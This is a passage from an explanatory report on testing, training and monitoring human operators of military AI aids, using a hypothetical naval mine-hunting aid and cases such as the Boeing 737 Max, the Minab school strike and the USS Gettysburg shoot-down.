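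Interviews are better for explaining behaviour than for counting it, because people can misremember events. Pilots in the simulator study by Mosier and colleagues remembered cues that had never appeared. To aid recall, testers can replay a recording of the moment when an operator accepted a wrong label and ask what the operator was looking at. An eye tracker can show whether the operator looked at the raw image.

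### A trial with three arms

The navy can put measured acceptance and catch rates straight into the joint-accuracy formula, but it should also check the formula's result directly in a trial that compares operators alone, the aid alone, and operators with the aid.

Recorded sonar images make it affordable to compare the operator, the aid and the two together, provided that divers or vehicles have since identified each object. The aid can classify the whole collection overnight. Each operator then classifies half of the images without the aid and half with it. Half of the operators start with the aid and half without, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Testers also swap the two sets of images between operators, so that every image appears in both conditions but no operator sees the same one twice. The operators need recent practice at working unaided, because if their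 own skills have faded after a year with the aid, the comparison will overstate its benefit.

Suppose the test collection holds 100 mines and 900 harmless objects, and the trial gives these results:

| Arm | Mines missed | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 14 | 126 | 86% |
| Aid alone | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Operators with the aid | 6 | 114 | 88% |

Without testing the aid alone, the navy would see a gain of two percentage points and deploy the aid. Including that test shows that operators make the aid less accurate overall but find four more mines, with 24 more false alarms. That is six wasted trips for each extra mine, which seems worthwhile.

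The trade-off between extra mines found and extra false alarms depends on how many mines the test includes. Testers put 100 mines into the collection because a realistic number would have been too small to measure misses well. If only ten objects in every thousand at sea are mines, the same error rates give 0.4 extra mines found and 26.4 extra false alarms, or 66 wasted trips for each extra mine. Testers should therefore report the rates for mines and harmless objects separately and recalculate the trade-off for the waters where the ship will work.

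Singh and Szajnfarber show that it is unsafe to assume an operator and an aid will together perform somewhere between their separate test results, although testing them separately would be cheaper. They simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the road ahead and either a human or an AI system judged whether each stretch was clear. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more with the terrain. The researchers then tried several ways of dividing the work, such as having a human approve the AI's judgements or assigning each the terrain it handled better. The combinations' results did not fall between those of the human alone and the AI alone. Enlarging the map while keeping the same density of mines greatly changed how some of the arrangements compared with others.

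The human operators in that study were also simulated. One of them accepted the AI's judgements more readily after each correct decision and became 20 percent stricter after the vehicle hit a mine. The simulation therefore shows that a combination of operator and machine can behave unexpectedly, but it does not show how real operators would behave. Accurate simulated operators would solve many of a tester's problems, but *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody can yet build validated simulations of this kind.

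### The Boeing 737 Max and the pilots it assumed

Helmer and colleagues also observe that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, and that programmes generally don't test whether people will. In a recent example from civil aviation, two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. MCAS is automation but not AI. It followed fixed rules and responded to the false reading as designed.

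Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise and counter an unwanted activation. According to a 2020 US House committee report, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. One slow response does not establish how long most pilots would take, but it was a good reason to measure response times across more pilots.

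Boeing ran simulator tests of an unwanted MCAS activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that those tests moved the tail surface as MCAS would but did not reproduce the sensor failure that triggered it in the accidents. That failure also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and produced conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. Pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered while the aircraft kept pitching down. Boeing had therefore tested its assumption about how pilots would respond against only one symptom of the failure.

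A test with a single crew could have been misleading either way. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. In Ethiopia, the crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but then could not move the tail surface by hand at the speed they were flying. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and they could not recover the aircraft.

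A useful test would have put ordinary airline pilots, not test pilots, through the complete failure with all its alarms, and continued until they either regained control or lost the aircraft. The same applies to the mine-hunting aid. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook warns against using engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews to assess training. If a golden crew catches 85 percent of the aid's errors and the fleet's ordinary crews catch 70 percent, a trial with the golden crew will show half the fleet's rate of uncaught errors. The navy can avoid this by choosing participants at random from the watch list, including recent arrivals.

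The trial also needs busy periods, because an operator who has nothing to do but check labels will check them well. Testers should time some of the aid's errors to coincide with a radio call, a second warning or a change of course, and others to follow two hours in which nothing happened. They can then measure how often operators catch the errors in each condition. The worst combinations should be tested in a simulator, because a real ship has to stay within safety limits.

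### Seeding errors without waking everyone up

An aid that is right 95 percent of the time makes an average of two errors in every 40 objects. Few errors will occur naturally during a trial, so testers add seeded errors, which are wrong outputs they insert deliberately. These should be mistakes the aid has made before. An error that a tester invents, such as labelling a shipwreck as a mine, may be too obvious, and catching it is little evidence that operators would catch the aid's real errors.

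Testing the software alone can help testers choose which conditions to test with operators. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends automated searches for conditions in which a system's performance changes abruptly. Testers might use such a search to run the aid through 10,000 simulated stretches of seabed and find that it starts to fail where thin sand covers rock. They could then spend their few hours with operators on that kind of seabed.

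Seeded errors are harder to use with a language model. If operators write their own questions, testers can't prepare every answer in advance, and someone has to judge each answer before counting the errors operators caught. One solution is to give every operator the same questions and stored answers. That makes the results comparable, but it doesn't test how well operators ask questions.

Frequent seeding can also make operators more watchful than they would be at sea. If eight of 40 outputs are wrong, an operator soon learns that the aid is right only 80 percent of the time and starts checking everything. The review by Lyell and Coiera supports this, as it found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids. Work on visual search suggests the effect may be large. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent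 of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Spreading the errors out makes a trial longer. Suppose an operator checks 40 objects an hour and must meet eight errors. At one error in five outputs, that takes an hour. At one in fifty it takes ten hours, and a trial with 25 operators grows from 25 operator-hours to 250. A programme without that much time could seed errors often for one group and rarely for another. If the first group catches 80 percent of its errors and the second 65 percent, the difference shows how much the seeding rate affects detection. The programme should then plan on 65 percent or lower, since real errors may be rarer still.

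### How many operators?

Suppose the navy expects operators to catch about 70 percent of the aid's errors and wants to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. If every error were independent of the others, the number needed would be

*n* = 1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.10² = 80.7

so 81 errors would do. In this formula, 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95 percent confidence, 0.70 × 0.30 measures how much a yes-or-no result varies, and 0.10 is the margin.

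Errors that the same operator meets are not independent. A careful operator tends to catch most of them and a tired one tends to miss most, so the eighth error given to an operator reveals less than the first. The within-operator correlation measures this likeness. It is 0 if an operator's results resemble one another no more than they resemble anybody else's, and 1 if each operator either catches everything or misses everything. With a correlation of 0.2 and *m* errors per operator, the number of operators needed is

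80.7 × [1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.2] / *m*

The part in square brackets, the design effect, is the factor by which the total number of errors has to grow. If each operator meets eight seeded errors, the design effect is 2.4, so the trial needs about 194 errors, or 25 operators. If each operator meets only the two natural errors in a set of 40 objects, the design effect is 1.2 and the trial needs 49 operators.

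| Errors per operator | Operators needed | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 49 | 98 |
| 4 | 33 | 132 |
| 8 | 25 | 200 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 75 | 17 | 1,275 |

The test needs at least 17 operators, however many errors each one meets, because the formula approaches 80.7 × 0.2, or 16.1, as *m* grows. With enough errors, the navy can measure each operator's catch rate almost exactly, but it wants to know the average for the whole fleet, and operators differ. A correlation of 0.2 around an average of 70 percent means that individual catch rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If the navy tested only six people, their average would be more than 10 points from the fleet's in nearly one trial in four, even if the testers knew each person's rate perfectly. Only testing more people would reduce this error. With 16 people, the average would be that far off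 in about one trial in twenty, which is the risk that 95 percent confidence allows.

These are minimum figures. With so few operators, a stricter calculation replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier and adds about two people. The correlation is also a guess until somebody measures it. With eight errors per operator, the trial needs 18 operators if the correlation is 0.1 and 39 if it is 0.4, so a small pilot trial to estimate it would be worth the money. The navy also has to do the calculation separately for false alarms and missed mines, because operators may be good at catching one and poor at the other.

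Comparing two designs takes many more people. Suppose a new display raises the catch rate from 70 to 80 percent, and the navy wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With eight errors per operator and separate groups, it needs about 88 operators for each display. Helmer and colleagues say that most military programmes can hope for tens of test participants at best, which is too few for a trial of this size. Having every operator use both displays reduces the number considerably, because the differences between people largely cancel out. Otherwise a programme can expect to detect only large improvements, and the absence of a clear difference would not prove that the displays are equally good.

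### Letting the crew play

Seeded errors cover only the failures that testers have thought of. The later Patriot incidents occurred particularly when a test departed from its script, so testers have reason to depart from it deliberately. They can do this through free play, in which they give the crew a mission, and perhaps an opposing team, and let the crew decide how to carry it out.

The crew of the mine-hunting ship might steer around flagged objects to save time. The detours take the ship off the sand and over rock, where the aid raises more false alarms, which lead to more detours. The aid and the crew each behave normally, but the channel takes twice as long to clear. A trial that showed operators a series of recorded images would not have revealed this problem, because their decisions could not have changed the ship's route.

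Free play helps testers find problems to measure, but it is a poor way to measure how often they happen. A problem that arises once in 20 watches has only about an even chance of appearing at all in 14 watches, and a crew that avoids it may have been lucky. Once testers have seen the detours in free play, they can write them into a scripted trial, run it with other crews and count how many crews end up over the rocks.

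## Training operators and monitoring the system in use

A trial of the mine-hunting aid tests crews who have had a certain amount of training, using one version of the software. Once the aid is in use, sailors forget what they learned, new ones join and engineers send out updates. The navy therefore has to maintain its operators' ability to catch the aid's mistakes, and needs a way to notice when that ability declines.

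### What a course should teach

Operators need a mental model good enough to predict what the aid will do. An instructor can check this with the same prediction exercise that testers use. Suppose an operator correctly predicts 18 of the aid's 20 labels over sand but only 10 of 20 over rock. With two possible labels, 10 of 20 is no better than guessing, so the operator understands how the aid works but still needs to learn how it fails.

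Training should therefore spend much of its time on the conditions where the aid does badly, such as rock under thin sand, and on what its mistakes look like on the screen. It should also include practice at taking over. Pressing the stop button is easy, but the operator then has to find out which objects the aid has already passed over, go back to the raw sonar image and carry on searching, perhaps while the bridge is asking for a new course. Patriot crews before 2003 had practised reacting quickly, but had little practice at doubting the system's output.

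### Practice with failures

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether experiencing automation failures in training makes people more careful. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the failures later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of them. Because the sample was so small, the experiment is better evidence about checking than about how often people follow wrong diagnoses.

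Juergen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell (2016) found that the kind of failure people see in training affects how they later respond to an aid's errors. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours and tested them a week later. During training, one group's aid was fully reliable, another's misdiagnosed faults, and the third's failed to detect them. People in the third group were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis in the test. The three courses also produced different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during the test. A sonar course that includes only missed mines may leave operators unprepared for false alarms, and one session may not be enough to have a lasting effect on their trust.

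Short refresher sessions can help operators spot rare targets. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2007 they reported that brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced those misses. A crew could do ten minutes of this practice before a watch. The laboratory task was simple and the tests came soon after the practice, so the navy would have to measure how long the benefit lasts at sea.

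### Simulated wingmen

The US Air Force has a similar training problem with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semiautonomous uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. In 2025 it set up an Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada to work out tactics for the jets in simulators and in flight. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises should be the next step in building operators' trust. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) adds that making airmen comfortable with AI agents will also take new doctrine and permissions.

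Kendall's advice is reasonable, but it is a recommendation, not a research finding. Simulated missions can also lead pilots to trust the aircraft more than they should. If a wingman does something dangerous in one mission out of a hundred, a pilot who flies 50 simulated missions has about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never seeing it, and may conclude that it never happens. Instructors have to insert such failures into the simulations, and engineers have to check that the simulated wingman fails in the same ways as the real one.

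### Colonoscopy in Poland

Operators can also lose skills. The best-known evidence is an observational study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. It covered four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the video during the examination. After its introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so many examinations without AI could be compared with those done before the software was introduced.

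The researchers counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| Examinations | Adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

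However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the months before or after AI arrived, and something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors could explain the result. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The bottom row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found fewer adenomas than they had without it a few months earlier. AI may have made up for only part of a real loss of skill, or busier clinics or different patients may have lowered both rates.

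Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College London, saw the study as a reason to be less enthusiastic about adopting such tools quickly. That seems fair even if the cause is uncertain. To determine the cause, researchers could randomly give AI to some doctors and not to others for several months, then have both groups work without it at the same pace.

Such a trial should also distinguish lost skill from a change of habit. Doctors who are used to software that draws a box around each polyp may search less actively without it, even if they can still recognise a polyp when they look at it. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that endoscopists' eyes moved less when this kind of software was running. A reminder or a few unaided sessions might restore a lapsed habit, but a lost skill would need proper retraining.

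Evidence from aviation suggests that skills fade unevenly. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation progressively switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, a sonar operator might remember how to work the controls but forget how to search a seabed. To give operators practice and regularly measure their unaided accuracy, the navy could schedule one watch in five without the aid, using recorded images or working in channels that another ship has already cleared.

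### What to log

The navy has to monitor the system in use to know whether the catch rate it measured in trials still holds. The ship should record each output, the software version, the seabed, the operator's response and the time it took. These records are easy to collect, but they show only what operators did. To learn whether the operators were right, someone must add later results from the disposal vehicle, divers or another ship's survey.

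| Record | A change that should trigger a check |
|---|---|
| Acceptances and overrides | The override rate moves by more than a third in either direction |
| Response time | Operators accept half of all labels in under two seconds |
| Later-confirmed errors | Any mine that both aid and operator missed |
| Audited sample | More uncaught errors than the trials predicted |
| Conditions of use | More than a tenth of the work is on seabeds the trials did not include |

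The figures are invented. Before fielding the system, the navy should set its own figures and name the officer who must act on them, because a warning sign is harder to explain away when everyone agreed on it in advance.

### When operators override less often

A falling override rate looks like good news. Operators override some correct outputs and some wrong ones, so with *p*, *a* and *c* again standing for the aid's accuracy, the acceptance rate and the catch rate, the override rate is

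*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

It falls when the aid makes fewer mistakes, and also when operators stop noticing them. In this invented example the two causes produce exactly the same rate:

| | At fielding | Better aid | Less attentive operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's accuracy | 90% | 97% | 90% |
| Correct outputs accepted | 95% | 95% | 96.5% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
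| Uncaught errors per 1,000 outputs | 40 | 12 | 65 |

Response times don't distinguish operators who have become skilled from those who have stopped looking, since both answer quickly. Operators' error reports don't help either, because they leave out the mistakes that operators didn't notice.

An audit can help show whether the aid has improved or operators have become less attentive. Each month the navy draws 300 outputs at random from those that operators accepted, and experts identify the objects without seeing the aid's label. They should find about 13 wrong labels at fielding, about 4 if the aid has since improved, and about 21 if operators have become less attentive. The navy might order a retest whenever an audit finds 21 or more wrong labels. If nothing had changed, this would happen by chance in about one audit in thirty. If operators had become as inattentive as in the last column,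 each audit would have roughly an even chance of triggering the retest, so the navy would probably know within two or three months. A smaller sample of overridden outputs would show whether operators are also rejecting more correct labels.

Random audits are a poor way to find missed mines because missed mines are so rare. If ten objects in every thousand are mines and the aid passes over one mine in twenty, the navy would need about six audits of 300 passed-over objects each to expect to find one missed mine. Airport security deals with the same problem by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener at once that the weapon was a test. A ship could insert recorded mines into the sonar display in the same way. The display would have to reveal each test before anyone changed course or launched a vehicle.

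### Software updates

An update can make a trial result out of date even when it improves the software. The version of the aid that was 93 percent accurate was predictably bad over rock, so operators learned to classify the rocky objects themselves. That left 11 errors over rock and 20 over sand in every thousand objects. If an update raised the aid's accuracy to 95 percent, with 10 errors over rock and 40 over sand, operators who kept their old habit would make 11 errors over rock and accept all 40 over sand. The combined accuracy of operator and aid would fall from 96.9 to 94.9 percent.

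Retraining would hardly help in this example, because an operator who now trusted the aid everywhere would still end up with 50 errors. The old version made mistakes more often, but they were easier to avoid.

In 2019, Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues found in experiments that a more accurate update could make people and AI perform worse together. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The old aid was right on 930 objects in a thousand, and the new one is right on at most 910 of those, so its compatibility is at most about 98 percent. Even so, the update introduces at least 20 new errors in places where operators had good reason to rely on the aid.

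Engineers can calculate compatibility overnight on stored images. They should then tell operators in which conditions the aid's behaviour has changed, and run a short trial with crews in those conditions. A small change to the screen may also need a trial. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 Max without describing it in the pilots' manual, so pilots had no mental model of it.

### The strike on the Minab school

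On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say more than 150 people died, about 120 of them schoolchildren (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. But an initial US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), and the evidence for this is now strong.

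Many people first suspected Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, can suggest targets, and lets staff plan strikes on one screen. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, summarise documents for it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. But that support can mean planning the route and the munitions, so the figure does not show that Maven chose the school as a target.

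The available reporting suggests that AI was not to blame for the deadly school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They think the compound in Minab was probably on a list of fixed targets that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had compiled over decades. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause. Most of these sources are unnamed, and some may want to protect the programme, but the published findings don't contradict them.

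The evidence about the target data is stronger. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* quotes a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said Central Command used coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. The databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although new walls and a separate entrance were visible from space and an internet search would have found the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

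Accounts of the human review contradict each other. Albergotti says people normally check each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested that comparison at Minab. On this account, reviewers who saw only the current image and an old label had little reason to doubt the target.

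In July, three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the motive was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. If it is true, the software had warned people that the data was old, and a clearer display would not have been enough to prevent the strike on the school.

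Staffing would then deserve as much attention as the screen. If an analyst needs half an hour to recheck a target, a thousand overdue targets need 500 hours, or about 60 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. A command without those analysts has to postpone strikes or skip the checks. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended a programme of deeper planning to protect civilians, which included live mapping of where they were. Current and former officials believe the programme would have reduced harm to civilians, though they can't show that it would have caught this target.

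The fullest official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The mission said the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there without adequately verifying it. It found no evidence that the building had been used for military purposes, and judged that the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence to recklessness. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had earlier argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

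The American findings remain unpublished. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation in April. Cohen's sources say that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026).

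According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and the military has tightened the rules for refreshing targets before a strike. But Maven can't correct the official databases it draws on. Analysts who know that Maven flags doubtful targets may also assume that an unflagged target has been checked, even when the system has no recent information about it. The Pentagon should test for this by giving analysts outdated targets that Maven has failed to flag and counting how many they catch.

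### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy has published much more about its own mistake on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. Gettysburg belonged to the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen. According to Task & Purpose, the cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire on it.

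U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shoot-down to a lack of joint training, cohesion across the group and "forceful backup" (the duty to speak up and step in when a colleague is making a mistake). The investigation found that people on watch across the group had enough information and time to prevent it.

The crew's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports regular outages of the data link between ships and aircraft, and faults in the friend-or-foe identification system that the group had left largely unrepaired. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 percent of their time under way apart. According to one account in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the ship's identification systems broke down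 11 times a day. After so many failures, the crew could have inferred very little from a missing friendly signal. A senior officer quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also cited the lack of chances to retrain with the group.

### Operator error or a design that invited it

An investigator who knows how an accident ended can easily see what the operator should have noticed. The psychologist James Reason popularised the substitution test as a check against this hindsight. The investigator considers whether another person with similar training would probably have done the same in the same circumstances.

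After an accident with the mine-hunting aid, the navy could test whether the operator or the design was at fault. It would rebuild the screen, workload and timing in a simulator and put 20 comparable operators through the scenario without telling them what went wrong. If 12 repeat the mistake, replacing the operator will not prevent the next accident. If none do, the case against the original operator is stronger but not conclusive. A design that leads one operator in seven to make the mistake would still produce 20 runs without it about 5% of the time, and people may be more alert in a simulator than on a real watch.

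Investigators can also use logs to check whether an accident was one instance of a common practice, as it was if operators across the fleet have accepted the same kind of wrong label without consequences. At Minab, investigators could count how many targets carried a warning about old data and how often commanders approved them anyway. If commanders bypassed nearly every warning, the command had made bypassing them routine, and its leaders are responsible for that. If commanders rechecked every other target, investigators would need to find out why they skipped this one. A commander who understood a warning and approved the target anyway made a deliberate choice rather than a slip, and a confusing display would not excuse it.

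Gettysburg shows that an investigation can find causes in both the crew's actions and their working conditions. The people on watch could have prevented the shoot-down and did not. They were also working with failing equipment, in a group they had rarely trained with, and most of the people who could have changed those conditions were not on watch that night. An inquiry that interviews only the crew will have trouble reaching those people.

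## Judging whether the work has been done

A reviewer must accept or reject the mine-hunting aid before it goes to sea. Unlike an accident investigator, who already knows that something went wrong, the reviewer must rely almost entirely on the programme's documents. The programme will certainly claim in them that it has integrated its operators, so the reviewer has to find out how far that work has gone and whether the evidence supports the claim.

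### Nine levels of human readiness

Engineers rate the maturity of a technology on nine Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs), a scale that NASA created in the 1970s. The nine Human Readiness Levels (HRLs) rate how ready the technology is for people to use, rather than how ready its users are. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body, published the HRL standard in 2021. The Department of Defense announced its adoption of the standard on 1 August 2025 (*DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels*, 2025). One official said that the department had previously been unable to quantify the maturity of a programme's human-systems integration.

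A draft of the standard, HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), pairs the two scales level by level:

| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers observe basic principles | Researchers identify the relevant human abilities and limits |
| 2 | Engineers formulate an application | Specialists set guidelines for human use |
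| 3 | A proof of concept works | Specialists turn an analysis of users' tasks into requirements |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | People try mock-ups on parts of the task |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Users from outside the design team try prototypes in partial simulations |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | Representative users test a working prototype in realistic simulations |
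| 7 | A prototype works in its operational environment | Representative users test the final development system there, on every task |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | Representative users validate the production system |
| 9 | The system succeeds in real missions | Specialists monitor how people and system perform in service |

Tests at human readiness level 6 must include emergencies and emphasise objective measures, so a questionnaire alone isn't enough. The human and technology readiness levels should rise together, because engineers make decisions at each stage that affect the operator. Early on, human readiness can safely be a level or two ahead, for example when designers try out sketches of a screen before anyone has written the software. But it can't reach level 7 first, because the tests at that level need the working system.

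### Technology at level 7, human readiness at level 4

Suppose the mine-hunting aid has classified objects successfully aboard a ship at sea, which puts it at technology readiness level 7. The design team has only shown mock-ups of its display to colleagues and two retired sonar operators, and calculated how long each task should take, so the aid is at human readiness level 4. No serving operator from outside the team has used it, even in a simulator.

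HFES rates this three-level gap as "very high" risk, its worst category. Engineers have essentially frozen the design by TRL 7, and from then on even a one-level gap is high risk.

Because of the gap, the programme is likely to discover problems with the display when it can no longer easily fix them. The first fleet operators to use the aid might find that its marker covers the part of the image they need to see. Moving the marker at level 4 would have meant redrawing a mock-up, but now the programme has to change software it has already demonstrated at sea and retest it. It will be tempted to add a slide to the training course instead. The reviewer should withhold production approval until the aid has passed levels 5 and 6, and make sure the schedule leaves time to redesign the display afterwards.

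The evidence doesn't support certainty that a programme will fail if human readiness lags. HFES bases its risk categories on reasoning about when designs freeze, and gives no failure rates for programmes with different readiness gaps. Sylvain Bruni of the engineering firm Aptima went further than this evidence allows when he told a 2026 conference panel that in such cases "you are going to fail", as Censer, editor of *Aerospace America*, reports.

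Matching ratings can also mislead, because the HRL mainly records which activities a programme has completed. Sandia National Laboratories, where the standard's lead author works, promotes it as a single number that anyone can understand. But two aids could both reach level 7 even though operators catch 80 percent of one aid's errors and 50 percent of the other's, if the second programme set itself an easier requirement.

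Developers may retrain an AI system long after its design is supposed to be frozen, so an HRL for the mine-hunting aid should specify the software version. Yalim and Handley (2025), in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, propose that AI systems meet both a technical and a social condition at every level. In their example, a model that ranks maintenance jobs passes level 4 only when it meets its performance targets and maintenance staff have tried a prototype. They illustrate the method with one case and don't test whether it leads to better systems.

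### From a claim to its evidence

An assurance case gives the reviewer more than a rating, because it sets out why the evidence should support the claim. Suppose the programme claims that operators will catch at least 70 percent of the aid's dangerous errors, meaning mines that it labels harmless. Several things must be true for that to happen:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason to doubt it |
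|---|---|---|
| The mine is visible on the operator's screen | Experts find it in 95% of stored images | The images came from a better sonar |
| Operators notice a visible mine | They notice 75% in a trial with seeded errors | Errors were far more common than at sea |
| Operators who notice it act in time | 90% do so in a simulator | Nobody called them on the radio |
| These results will last | The navy plans monthly audits | Nobody has paid for the audits |

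Each percentage looks respectable, but an operator has to see the mine, notice it and act. If each figure applies to the cases that passed the step before, operators catch

0.95 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 64 percent

of the dangerous errors. The claim of 70 percent fails, although three separate test reports might each have recorded a success. The reviewer should also ask for a trial of the whole sequence, in case the steps affect one another. Even a measured rate of 70 percent would not be enough if the trial had a margin of ten points either way. It would support a claim of "at least 60 percent".

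The column of doubts matters most, because people who want approval tend to collect evidence that supports it. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Its compilers had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". The fatal fault involved fuel and a hot pipe, not an operator's mistake, but a reviewer who had counted the open hazards could have sent the document back.

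### Signs of box-ticking

A reviewer with one afternoon could start with these:

| Sign | Why it matters | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The HSI plan consists of the word "surveys" | Opinions of an aid poorly predict how people use it | Acceptance and catch rates |
| Engineers or hand-picked experts formed the test crew | Ordinary crews may do worse | How the programme chose the crew |
| There is no function allocation | Some tasks may belong to nobody | A list of tasks, including monitoring and breakdowns |
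| "The operator will intervene" | The safety argument may rest on a guess | Response times from a realistic failure |
| The trials never changed the design | They may have come too late to matter | A list of faults found and what engineers did about each |
| Results carry no software version | They may describe a different product | Results for the version on offer |

One warning sign does not always justify rejecting a programme. Surveys may be enough evidence for software that sorts holiday requests, where somebody can correct a mistake with an email. The reviewer should reject the mine-hunting aid if nobody has tested the assumption that the operator will intervene, since the navy relies on that intervention to protect against missed mines. If the evidence is good but narrow, the reviewer can accept the aid only for the conditions in the trials, such as sandy channels by day.

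### How often programmes do the work

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many US defence programmes integrate their operators properly. The available evidence is expert opinion and one small study.

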